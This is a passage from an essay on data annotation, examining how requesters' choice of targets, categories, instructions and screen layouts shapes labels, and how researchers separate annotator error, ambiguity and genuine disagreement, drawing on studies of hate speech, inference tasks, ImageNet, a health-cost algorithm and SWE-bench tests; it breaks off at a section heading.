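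Critics usually have in mind what philosophers call Equal Validity, the idea that radically different ways of seeing the world are equally valid. Pérez Navarro (2022), in *Equal Validity or Nonneutrality?*, argues that even relativists are not committed to it, because it conflicts with Nonneutrality, the thesis, also attributed to them, that no standpoint is neutral. This seems right, since declaring all standpoints equal would require a neutral one.

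### Careless and repugnant answers

Plank's definition excludes errors, but a stored label looks the same whether the annotator was thoughtful or careless. The annotator who said that the two sentences about technology conflict with each other may have clicked the wrong button or had an unusual interpretation. Cabitza and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem. Xu and colleagues say that annotators' written reasons help but do not fully solve it.

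Aroyo and Welty removed annotators who consistently disagreed with the crowd and did not generally agree with any other annotator. They report that their measures were more than 90% effective at identifying low-quality workers. But a careful annotator with a rare opinion could fail the same test. Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking whether annotators give the same answer twice, or including a few items on which nobody could reasonably disagree. These checks are better suited to perspectivism because they can identify careless annotators without excluding people for unpopular views.

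Checking that an annotator repeats an answer and can explain it does not filter out answers that are sincere but repugnant. Suppose an annotator labels an invented post calling journalists vermin "neutral" because he agrees with it. He would give the same answer next week and could explain it clearly. A perspectivist can say that recording his opinion does not endorse it, and a researcher studying hostility to the press would want to know about it. But training a moderation system to give his opinion weight needs a separate justification.

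Fleisig and colleagues argue that requesters should state the limits of acceptable disagreement, which most perspectivist work leaves implicit. Annotators might reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". They also want requesters to decide openly whether everyone's answer counts equally. Equal weight may suit a community setting its own norms, but a medical task needs people with medical knowledge, and for some tasks personal experience is a form of expertise. This is sensible, but it brings back part of the view that perspectivists set out to replace, because someone, usually the requester, has to write a rule about which answers are valid.

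### When a system must make one decision

A platform either removes a post or leaves it up, and a soft label of 60% toxic does not determine which it should do. Some uses of labels don't require such a choice. Sirotkina trained a classifier on about 82,000 ratings by 5,575 American adults to predict how different political and social groups would judge the same image. Merging the ratings would have removed the differences she wanted to study. A language model can also sometimes satisfy people who seem to disagree. If one annotator prefers an answer because it is concise and another prefers a different answer because it is free of discrimination, to use an example from Fleisig and colleagues, the model could give a third answer that is both.

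Developers could also give each user a different result, but Fleisig and colleagues warn that this might reinforce misinformation a user already believes. It would also do little for people who are attacked online, because hiding a post from them does not stop others from reading it.

For cases that require a single decision, Xu and colleagues draw an analogy with courts. When judges disagree, the majority's ruling binds everyone, but the court also records the dissenting opinions, which people can use to hold the court to account and to argue later cases. An AI system could similarly give one decision and report the views against it. A system can therefore keep disagreement and still act decisively. For example, a platform could remove a post, record that its annotators were divided, and give such posts priority on appeal.

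But a dissenting judge explains what the majority got wrong and may argue that the court asked the wrong question, while an annotator usually leaves only a label chosen from a menu. Judges also have public authority and sign their opinions, whereas annotators are typically anonymous and work for the requester. For annotator disagreement to work like judicial dissent, requesters would have to record annotators' reasons, show those reasons to the people affected and be willing to reconsider. They would also need a standard for judging the final decision. Fleisig and colleagues note that researchers still lack ways to judge a model's single output other than comparing it with the merged label.

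### Who still chooses the categories?

Perspectivism preserves annotators' differing answers without necessarily changing their working conditions. In *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, Valette (2024) treats annotation as a case of scientific management, in which managers divide a job into small, standardised tasks. Valette uses this analysis to place perspectivism ideologically, and also examines its concept of truth. Xu and Jurgens cite Valette to support the methodological point that detailed label schemes may inflate disagreement when poor working conditions make annotators less consistent. Some of the apparent perspectives in a dataset could then result from fatigue.

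Pressure to comply creates the opposite problem. If Gonzalo, whom Miceli and Posada interviewed, labelled hate speech the way he thought his requester wanted, storing his label separately would preserve only his guess at the requester's view. Perspectivists can accept this criticism and also ask for better working conditions. Valette likewise proposes ways to overcome the limits of annotation in general, including those of perspectivism.

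Even well-paid annotators who speak freely have to answer the requester's question. Cabitza and colleagues say the usual process begins with a "top-down" definition of the eligible labels, and their definition of strong perspectivism does not require a requester to change that step. In the facial recognition project in Sofia, keeping every annotator's choice of "ethnicity" for a Nigerian's photograph would have replaced one wrong label with a distribution over several wrong labels.

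Perspectivists such as Cabitza and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to let annotators choose several labels, answer "none of these" or say that the whole list is inadequate. In one of Aroyo and Welty's experiments, annotators chose "other" more often than any of the 16 medical relations on the list, which showed that the list did not suit the sentences. The researchers could not have learned this with only one annotator per sentence.

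The requester still decides whether to act on such a finding, and still chooses the items, the annotators and the purpose of the model. Crowd truth also needs a fairly short list of categories that stays the same for every sentence, so that researchers can combine the scores. Fleisig and colleagues cite work arguing that inclusion can forestall more radical change. For example, a facial recognition dataset with a wider range of faces does not address the problem of surveillance. Strong perspectivism addresses the complaint that majority voting throws away annotators' views. Keeping every vote does not address Miceli and colleagues' other complaint, that the annotators had no say in the categories.

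## How far categories and instructions decide the labels

Perspectivists keep every annotator's answer, but the requester still writes the question. How much this matters depends on how many labels would change if somebody else wrote the question. Researchers have measured such changes for several of the requester's choices, from what the dataset is meant to measure to the order of questions on a screen. A change in the labels shows only that other labels were possible. It takes more evidence to show that the change reflects the requester's purposes or social position, and still more to show that the labels were wrong or unfair.

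### Choosing what to measure

Health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so many health systems use software to rank patients by risk. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used tool of this kind that affected millions of patients. Its developers had trained it to predict health care costs as a stand-in for how ill patients were.

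Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems had spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, and the algorithm scored them lower as a result. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* revisits the case and notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. No annotator had misread anything, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity.

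More careful labelling would not have helped either. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement, which in its simplest form is

Y = μ + ε

where Y is the recorded label, μ is the item's true value, and ε is error from sources such as ambiguous items, annotators' habits and fatigue. Collecting more labels for each item averages out some of the error. But the requester decides what μ stands for, and if it stands for cost, then perfect labels are a perfect measure of cost.

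The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias using data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. The new target reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

The cost labels were wrong for deciding who needed care, and unfair to the sick patients who missed out, but they would have suited a finance department planning next year's budget. It is less clear whose purposes they served. Cost was convenient to measure, and the manufacturer's willingness to change the label suggests that convenience was the main reason for choosing it. The study doesn't test whether a different sort of requester would have chosen better, though Harding would expect people who had struggled to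 see a doctor to notice the flaw sooner.

### Choosing the categories

Once the requester has decided what to measure, the category list limits which labels annotators can give. ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words, including its nouns for people. The full collection, much larger than the 1,000-class version used to compare classifiers, had about 2,800 categories for people, including "kleptomaniac". In 2019 the makers judged more than half of these unsafe and began removing them. Some were slurs, and others sorted strangers by traits such as religion or sexual orientation.

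The removal is good evidence that the labels were wrong, apart from the offence they caused. A photograph of someone's face does not show whether they steal compulsively, so even a careful annotator had no grounds for the label. The makers' purposes explain little here. They wanted broad coverage of English nouns, and a list made for a dictionary included many words that nobody can apply just by looking at a photograph.

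The rule that each image gets one label is less controversial but affects far more of the standard test images. Volkov and colleagues found several valid labels for a third of them. The photograph of a desk could have been labelled "keyboard" or "mouse", and either would be true. When a developer grades a classifier against that one label, the classifier loses a point for correctly naming another object in the picture.

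Hate speech datasets also differ in whether annotators can give one item two labels. An older collection of 25,000 tweets treated "hate speech" and "offensive language" as mutually exclusive. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) thought this rule too restrictive and difficult to apply, so when they reused some of the tweets in *Annotation Sensitivity*, they let annotators choose both. Under the old rule, a tweet labeled hateful cannot also count as offensive, so the two datasets would give different figures for offensive language even if all annotators read the tweets the same way.

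Race labels depend even more obviously on the list of categories. The facial recognition client in Sofia offered "Chinese", "Japanese" and "Korean", while another requester in Miceli and Posada's study offered only "Asian". A woman from Seoul would be "Korean" in one dataset and "Asian" in the other, and both labels would be accurate. A requester can justify that difference in detail by the purpose of the data. But neither list had a category that fitted a Nigerian, and a false label is harder to justify. That gap reflects an American view of race, and it is the strongest evidence from category lists that labels follow the requester's social position, though it falls short of showing it.

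Gender categories can have the same fault. If the only options are "male" and "female", annotators cannot record that they can't tell from the picture, or that the person is neither.

### Asking for facts or for a verdict

A requester who wants to detect rule-breaking could ask annotators whether an item breaks the rule, or ask whether it has the features the rule forbids and work out the verdict from their answers. The two methods look equivalent, and the second seems more objective.

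Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that the labels differ. The researchers wrote four simple codes: a dress code for an office or school, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules about dogs, and a forum's rules about comments. Each code forbade three things. The dog rules, for instance, banned dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

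For each code, the researchers chose 2,000 images or comments and recruited workers in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk. One group said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker said yes to any. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified the verdict. Twenty people in each group judged every item. The feature questions, which Balagopalan and colleagues call "descriptive", did not ask for personal opinions, unlike the descriptive annotation that Röttger and colleagues discuss.

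The questions about features produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs.

Some of this could be arithmetic, because one mistaken "yes" out of three was enough for a violation. If workers wrongly reported each feature 5% of the time, independently, a harmless item would count as a violation about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). But this can't be the whole explanation, because for 11 of the 12 features, workers who had read the rule were also less likely to report the feature itself.

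The researchers also tested other explanations. In a third version, they told workers what the description was for, such as judging whether clothes could be worn in an office or school, and the gap remained. Neither asking about compliance instead of violation nor asking for the reasons before the verdict made a significant difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone, a risk that a wrong description doesn't carry.

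Balagopalan and colleagues also trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the verdicts of people who had read the rule. Classifiers trained on the factual labels were less accurate and more likely to report violations where people saw none. Using the factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training and validation data. For the forum comments, switching a small model's training labels from factual labels to verdicts improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the factual labels and using a larger model improved it by only 2.1%.

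These results show that labels can depend on the purpose of the question even when the items and the rule stay the same. The results are not evidence about social position, because both groups came from the same pool of workers and the gap remained after the researchers controlled for the available demographic information.

Whether the harsher labels were wrong depends on what the system is for. If it is supposed to judge as people do, they were wrong, and anyone it wrongly accuses has a grievance. But a landlord who wants no large dogs at all could say that the lenient workers failed to apply the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which way of judging is correct. The workers were also judging imaginary tenants and pupils, and people actually responsible for a building or a school might be stricter.

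### Rewriting the instructions

Röttger and colleagues' experiment showed that detailed guidelines can produce far more agreement among annotators than a short definition. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found a similar improvement when the same people used two versions of the instructions. The three first classified 100 passages by whether they concerned an adversary's domestic politics, using instructions based on a published article. Their Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.27. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They then wrote clearer definitions, with rules for what to include and how to treat mixed cases, and when they classified the passages again, alpha rose to about 0.64.

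The same researchers wrote the new rules and applied them to passages they had already seen, so people new to the task would probably have improved less. Even so, agreement on the same passages rose so much that many labels must have changed.

Instructions can also increase disagreement. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared 60 annotators who were prompted to draw on their lived experience with 44 who were not. The prompted group rated the items as more harmful on average (3.12 against 2.78), gave more varied labels, and differed from the other group on which people the items targeted. A requester who wants a single rule would see the added variety as a failure, but a perspectivist might see it as the reason to use the prompt.

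The examples in the instructions matter too, at least when annotators write material instead of just labelling it. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets for testing language understanding, most of which consist of questions that paid workers wrote. The researchers looked for the most common word pattern among the examples in each set of instructions. On average, about 73% of the examples followed that pattern, and so did about 61% of the items workers produced. One dataset is meant to test whether a model understands how long events last. Every example in its instructions used the phrase "how long", and so did 87.6% of the workers' questions.

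To check whether "how long" is simply the natural way to ask about duration, Parmar and colleagues had graduate students write questions for the same task with and without examples in the instructions. The phrase appeared in 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. For a second task, the share of questions that followed the main pattern was 32% with examples and 8% without. Only ten students took part, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the effect was large in both tasks.

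A question like "How long was his mother ill?" can have a correct answer, but a high score may reflect skill with one type of question. On a dataset about numerical reasoning, a model trained only on questions that followed the main pattern scored 75.7 on similar questions and 31.8 on the rest. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained it on all the questions, which suggests that some variety in the training data can solve the problem. Parmar and colleagues' results, which have little to do with anyone's values, support the claim that other requesters would have produced different data and give a reason to doubt broad claims about what a test measures.

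### Changing the layout of the screen

It is natural to think that small details of presentation would not affect a judgment as serious as whether a post is hateful. Kern and colleagues tested this with 3,000 tweets and 917 American annotators, whom they assigned at random to five versions of the same task. Everyone had the same definitions and examples. Only the arrangement of the questions differed:

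| Arrangement | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

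The share of hate speech labels ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across versions of the task. Annotators who went through all their tweets twice, once for each question, reported less of whichever category came second, possibly because they were tired. Annotators who saw both questions on one screen applied both labels least often. Kern and colleagues suspect this version is the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. They also describe an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues that found an effect of about the same size. Annotators in that experiment labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

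The majority labels from the five versions often differed for individual tweets, with an alpha between 0.48 and 0.60 for hate speech. The overall percentages are better evidence of the layout's effect than these differences, which overstate it. Each version had different annotators and only three labels per tweet, so some majorities would have changed even with identical screens.

Kern and colleagues also trained language classifiers on the labels from each version. The choice of version had a noticeable but modest effect on performance. On a test set combining all five versions, balanced accuracy for offensive language (the average of the accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) ranged from 77.2% to 80.2%. Classifiers did no better on labels from their own version than on labels from the others, so they had apparently not learned to identify hate speech differently from each layout.

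Annotators may also judge an item by comparison with the ones before it. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator noticed that after several highly subjective texts, the next one seemed more objective than it otherwise would have. Shuffling the items separately for each annotator, as that project did, prevents the order from consistently skewing the scores of particular texts, although it makes individual scores less comparable.

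These experiments are the clearest evidence that labels can differ without anyone's interests being involved. Putting two questions on one screen only saves the requester some time, and the groups of annotators did not differ in background. The experiments don't show that any of the labels were wrong, because nobody knows which layout gives the right percentage. Kern and colleagues say that the effect is noise if each tweet has one correct label. If the versions are equally valid, the researcher has unintentionally changed the concept. Either way, a critic who finds that hate speech is labeled differently in two datasets should rule out the layout as the cause before blaming the requesters' politics.

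Labels from language models also depend on how the task is designed. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. The share labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and design. A design's effect on people does not reliably predict its effect on models. Asking the two questions together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by about 6 percentage points, but raised the models' share by almost 3 points.

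### When a program does the grading

Software tests can reflect a requester's point of view, even though they give a program the same pass-or-fail result every time. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, found many tests that rejected working programs.

Each task comes from a real problem that a programmer repaired in an open-source project. The model sees a description of the problem and the unrepaired code, but not the tests that grade its solution, which came with the programmer's repair. In one task, the tests call a function named "get_annotation", a name that the programmer chose and the description never mentions. A model can solve the problem and still fail by choosing another name. In another task, the original repair fixed three faults. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

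OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests required details that the description did not, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description did not specify. Another 5.1% had other serious faults. Such faults are probably less common among the tasks that o3 solved reliably, since a test that rejects good solutions makes a task harder to pass.

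The hidden requirements also gave an advantage to models that had seen the answers. GPT-5.2, a later model, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included a new setting that the tests required but the description didn't mention, and correctly named the software version that had introduced it.

This case supports the claims about purpose and about error, though it has nothing to do with social position. Programmers wrote the tests to check their own repairs, and the tests were good enough for that. The benchmark's makers used them to grade any solution anyone might write. Failing a program that does what the description asks is a mistake by the benchmark's own standard, so critics can call the label wrong without appealing to their own values. Cost had much the same fault as a measure of medical need, since it was, like the tests,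 a convenient record made for another purpose.

Faults like these are hard to remove. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* had already reported that tests in the original SWE-bench were too specific, and three engineers had checked every task in the new version. After the audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation when it found that about 30% of the replacement's tasks were broken too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 27.4%, while human engineers put it at 34.1%. Some of the tests were instead too lenient and accepted incomplete repairs.

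### When new instructions should change little

For many items, a requester can't get whatever label they want by rewriting the instructions. No wording would lead a competent zoologist to label the sidewinder in ImageNet a viper from the Sahara, unless it redefined the words. Instructions should matter less where the categories follow sharp differences between things, and more where annotators have to decide where one category ends and another begins.

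Several findings fit this expectation. Kern and colleagues cite survey research showing that wording and order affect answers to questions about opinions more than answers to questions about facts. In Balagopalan and colleagues' meal experiment, the two groups' verdicts differed significantly on 37.8% of all images, but on up to 63.3% of the contentious ones (those where at least a fifth of the people describing the image disagreed with the rest). Both figures would probably be lower for ordinary school meals, because the researchers chose items that might arguably break a rule.

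The figures for the forum comments are too small to count against the expectation, even though the two groups differed significantly on a larger share of the uncontentious comments (4.9%) than of comments overall (3.5%). The researchers' test can show a difference by chance on up to 5% of items even when there is none. With only 20 answers from each group, it can also miss real differences.

Nakamura and colleagues provide a more direct test, though with language models in place of people. They gave seven models 64 versions of the instructions for each of 14 classification tasks, adding or removing parts such as the definition and the classification rules. For every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, the labels changed more on texts that had divided the human coders. In the tasks where people agreed relatively well, GPT-OSS-20B gave different labels under two randomly chosen versions about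 4% of the time on texts where the human coders were unanimous, and about 17% of the time on the others.

*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the expectation. Liu asked two small models to sort questions by the type of answer they called for, such as a person, a location or a number. The six categories are meant to be distinct, yet the accuracy of one model, GPT-4o mini, ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% across 20 wordings of the same request. One possible reason is that the best and worst wordings both listed the categories without defining them. "What is an atom?" could call for a "description" or an "entity", and the names alone do not settle which, so annotators can be left guessing at boundaries that seemed clear to the person who wrote the list.

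Liu also reports that wording hardly affected the models' ratings of how true political claims were, and concludes that factual knowledge steadies their answers. But this result depends on Liu's main measure, which gave partial credit for nearby grades on a six-grade scale. When only identical grades counted, ratings under two different wordings matched on just 46% to 71% of the claims.

The evidence for the limit is reasonable but mostly indirect. None of these experiments randomly assigned people different instructions for a plainly factual task, such as telling cats from dogs, and wording may affect models in ways that it does not affect people.

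Sharp categories protect labels against changes in the wording of the instructions, but not against changes in what the requester chooses to measure. Two clerks who read the same hospital bill will record the same sum, however the request is worded. But if the requester had asked how ill the patients were instead, their ranking would have been different.

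## How much disagreement is error, ambiguity or difference of opinion

Annotators who see the same item, instructions and screen still disagree. Suppose two people judge whether the post "Nice work, genius" is offensive, and only one says yes. One may have clicked the wrong button, and the requester would want to correct that mistake. The post may be ambiguous because nothing in it shows whether the writer was sincere, and the requester would want to look for more context. Or both people may read it as sarcasm but disagree about whether such sarcasm is offensive. The requester then has to choose between stating a rule and keeping both answers.

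The recorded labels are identical in all three cases, so researchers need further evidence to tell them apart. Each source of disagreement should leave different signs:

| Source | When the same person labels the item again | When people review their answers | Where the disagreement appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The answer often changes | They withdraw it | Scattered over items, or concentrated in careless or untrained annotators |
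| Ambiguity | The answer may change | They stand by it but can see the case for the other | On particular items, within every group of annotators |
| Difference of opinion | The answer stays the same | They stand by it and reject the other | Between the same people, on item after item |

None of these signs is conclusive. A stable answer can still be an error, since someone who mistakes a grass snake for a viper will probably do so again next month. Training should reduce errors, but detailed instructions also reduce differences of opinion, because annotators who follow them set their own opinions aside. A drop in disagreement after training is good evidence of error only if annotators were taught what the question meant and not which answer to give.

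Chew and colleagues express the distinction mathematically by splitting up the error term in their measurement model. In simplified form, the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t is

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the shared interpretation of the item, and δᵢⱼ is the annotator's settled departure from it (a difference of opinion). βⱼ is the item's difficulty, ρᵢ is the annotator's general habits, such as strictness, and σᵢⱼₜ is passing lapses, such as those from fatigue. If each person labels each item once, nobody can separate δᵢⱼ from σᵢⱼₜ, because both are specific to that person and item. A second label from the same person helps, because a settled opinion should recur more reliably than a lapse.

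### Collecting many more votes

Most of the careful tests use natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The task seems to have right answers, so researchers long assumed that asking more annotators would reveal them.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and showed each pair to 50 people. Each person used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was, given the first. After the researchers removed unreliable raters and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

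If the disagreement were noise around one correct answer, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted one model with a single bell curve and another that could use several, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. For 20% of the pairs, the second model found a substantial second cluster of ratings, and the extra clusters generally improved the predictions. In one such pair, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something is necessarily forceful. Most pairs had only one cluster, however, so the traditional view that disagreement is noise describes them fairly well.

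Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether raters disagreed because the sentences lacked context, which left them to imagine different situations. They collected ratings for single words, whole sentences and full paragraphs. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could explain some of the increase. Their measure of separate clusters, which fatigue should affect less, rose between words and sentences but not between sentences and paragraphs. More context therefore did not reduce disagreement, though the results are weaker evidence that it made people's interpretations diverge.

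Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs in the ChaosNLI dataset. They chose pairs from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, on which only three of the original five annotators had chosen the majority label. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs when 100 labels were counted.

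Some of the original disagreement disappeared. Three of the five original annotators had said that a sentence describing a woman on a bench wearing headphones implied that she was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators said it did not. Other disagreements remained, and the new annotators split 50 to 50 on whether a person gliding with a huge parachute was "falling to safety".

Nie and colleagues then showed 200 pairs from each dataset to another 100 people. The two panels' answers split in nearly the same proportions, with an average distance of 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI on a scale where 0 means identical. Their majority answers matched on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs. Random clicking would not produce such similar splits on individual items, and the researchers had blocked people who often failed questions with near-unanimous answers.

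Disagreement that recurs with new annotators can still come from a common mistake. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes an inference task on which annotators disagreed even though typically only one label was correct. They had trouble imagining a situation other than the one that first came to mind, and another hundred annotators would presumably have had the same trouble.

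Collecting more votes also doesn't distinguish ambiguity from difference of opinion. Researchers can try to separate the two by letting each annotator choose several labels, so that anyone who notices an ambiguity can record it. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports that 83% of responses still contained only one label, so much of the variation was between people who each chose a single label. The sentences may still have been ambiguous, because readers often settle on one meaning without noticing another.

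### Asking the same people again

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) tested whether annotators agree with themselves. They chose 50 items from each of four language tasks and asked 16 crowd workers to label them all twice, two weeks apart.

| Task | Two different people agree | The same person agrees after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
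| Sentiment (positive, negative or objective) | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether an expression refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Two annotators disagreed about 33% of the time, but annotators also disagreed with their own earlier answers about 26% of the time. Much of the disagreement between annotators would therefore have appeared even if the requester had asked one person twice. Only the remaining 7 or 8 percentage points are evidence of stable differences between people.

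That remainder was larger for inference (14 points) than for offensive language (6 points), although people usually regard offensiveness as more subjective. The study used few items and annotators, so this contrast may not hold elsewhere. The researchers also chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the overall rate of inconsistency is probably higher than on ordinary data. Every annotator's consistency fell between 67.5% and 81.5%, so a few careless people do not explain the inconsistency.

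Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use such figures to sort individual items. An item should be a matter of opinion if people agree with themselves but not with each other, and ambiguous or difficult if they don't agree with themselves either. By this method, 14.5% of the items were matters of opinion and 36.5% were ambiguous or difficult.

To check the method, two postdoctoral researchers read the items and classified them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications were not significantly related to the consistency figures. The researchers also disagreed with each other, with kappas ranging from 0.02 for reference to 0.47 for inference. Abercrombie and colleagues concluded that they had failed to validate the method, so the two percentages are not reliable estimates. The finding that individuals are inconsistent doesn't depend on those percentages.

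### Asking annotators to judge their reasons

A person's reasons can show whether an unusual answer was a mistake. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs from ChaosNLI and write a one-sentence reason for each label. Annotators could give a pair more than one label. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each reason made sense for its label. They reviewed all 1,933 labels and reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them.

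In one item, four annotators read that a newspaper's price for preprints (printed inserts) might be as low as 5 or 6 cents. They had to judge whether it followed that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two answered that the text gave no maximum. The third said that it did follow, apparently after confusing cents with dollars, and later rejected that answer. The fourth said that the sentences conflicted because 5 cents is not $5. This annotator also withdrew the answer later, although two colleagues still found it reasonable.

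Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error only if everyone who had given it for that item later rejected their own reason for it. Of the 878 distinct labels on the 500 items, 129 (about 15%) were errors by this definition. Removing them lowered the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. If one label per item is the minimum, errors accounted for about a third of the labels beyond that minimum.

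The surplus shrank further under a stricter test, which kept a label only if at least two of the other three annotators accepted a reason for it, leaving 1.28 labels per item. However, colleagues may reject a reason because they hold a different opinion, so the labels removed were not necessarily all mistakes. Agreement, measured with a version of Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after annotators reviewed their own answers, and to 0.69 after their colleagues reviewed them. The second increase is partly a product of the method, because deleting labels that most colleagues reject will almost always raise agreement.

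Even in the self-reviews, some annotators may have changed their minds rather than noticed a mistake, because they had just read one another's reasons. Chew and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the chance of someone rejecting their own answer depended heavily on the annotator and hardly at all on the item. Some annotators either made far more mistakes than others or judged their own work much more harshly. There were only four annotators, so the 15% figure could have been quite different with another four.

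Chew and colleagues also modelled how annotators judged one another's reasons. They estimated how much the judgments varied with the judge (a variance of 1.16), the item (0.94), the particular pair of annotator and judge (0.23) and the annotator who had written the reason (0.02). They concluded that the data fit individual truths better than a single shared one. This seems too strong. The pair effect, which would appear if some people consistently shared an interpretation, is only about a quarter the size of the item effect, and the large judge effect may reflect how lenient each judge was. The disagreement seems to come from a mixture of ambiguous items and differences between people. Chew and colleagues caution that a pair might agree because they learned from the same examples or use the same shortcut.

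### Causes of disagreement about offensive language

Inferring the cause of a disagreement from the text itself would be much cheaper. *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) proposed a classification of the reasons for disagreement in subjective tasks. According to Xu and Jurgens, its four main categories are sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and subjectivity was the most common in offensive language detection.

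Annotators plausibly disagree about offensive language because they hold different views about swearing and insults. But a researcher who sees annotators disagree about a post on a divisive topic can only infer that their views caused it, since one of them may have misread the post or been tired. In the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, two postdoctoral researchers who tried to identify the causes of disagreement over offensive language reached a kappa of just 0.26. This doesn't refute the result of Sandri and colleagues, who used different categories, but it is a reason to check such classifications with the annotators themselves.

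In the retest, people changed about a quarter of their answers about offensive language after two weeks, which also complicates the claim that subjectivity causes most of the disagreement. If the disagreement came mostly from settled opinions, their answers should have stayed much the same. Subjectivity could still be the main cause, because people may have no settled opinion about a borderline insult and decide differently each time.

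### Intensive care consultants

Experts also disagree in fields where mistakes can be fatal. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, asked 11 intensive care consultants at a Glasgow hospital to label the same patient data independently. They trained a separate model on each consultant's labels and tested all 11 on data from patients at another hospital. Agreement between the models was low, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.255. A patient's assessment could depend on which consultant had labelled the training data.

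The models disagreed more about whether to discharge a patient (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.174) than about whether the patient would die (0.267). This may be because death is a fact that doctors try to predict, while discharge also depends on how much risk a doctor considers acceptable. If so, disagreement about discharge reflects differences of opinion as well as error. Comparing the models cannot confirm this, because it does not show whether two consultants accepted different levels of risk or one of them made mistakes.

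The researchers also found that models trained on a majority vote of all the consultants performed worse than models trained on a consensus of only those whose labels a model could learn to predict. Predictable labels are a useful sign that a consultant is consistent, because a model can learn a stable rule from the patient data but not random slips. But a model can learn a consistent mistake as easily as sound judgment, so predictability does not show which consultant is best.

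Even experts can disagree with their own earlier labels. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and assigned each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The divisions were fairly stable, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73, but the kappas for the functions were only 0.17 to 0.29, even though the expert had invented the categories. The case is extreme because it involves a single reader and categories that had names but no definitions.

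### How models handle agreed and disputed items

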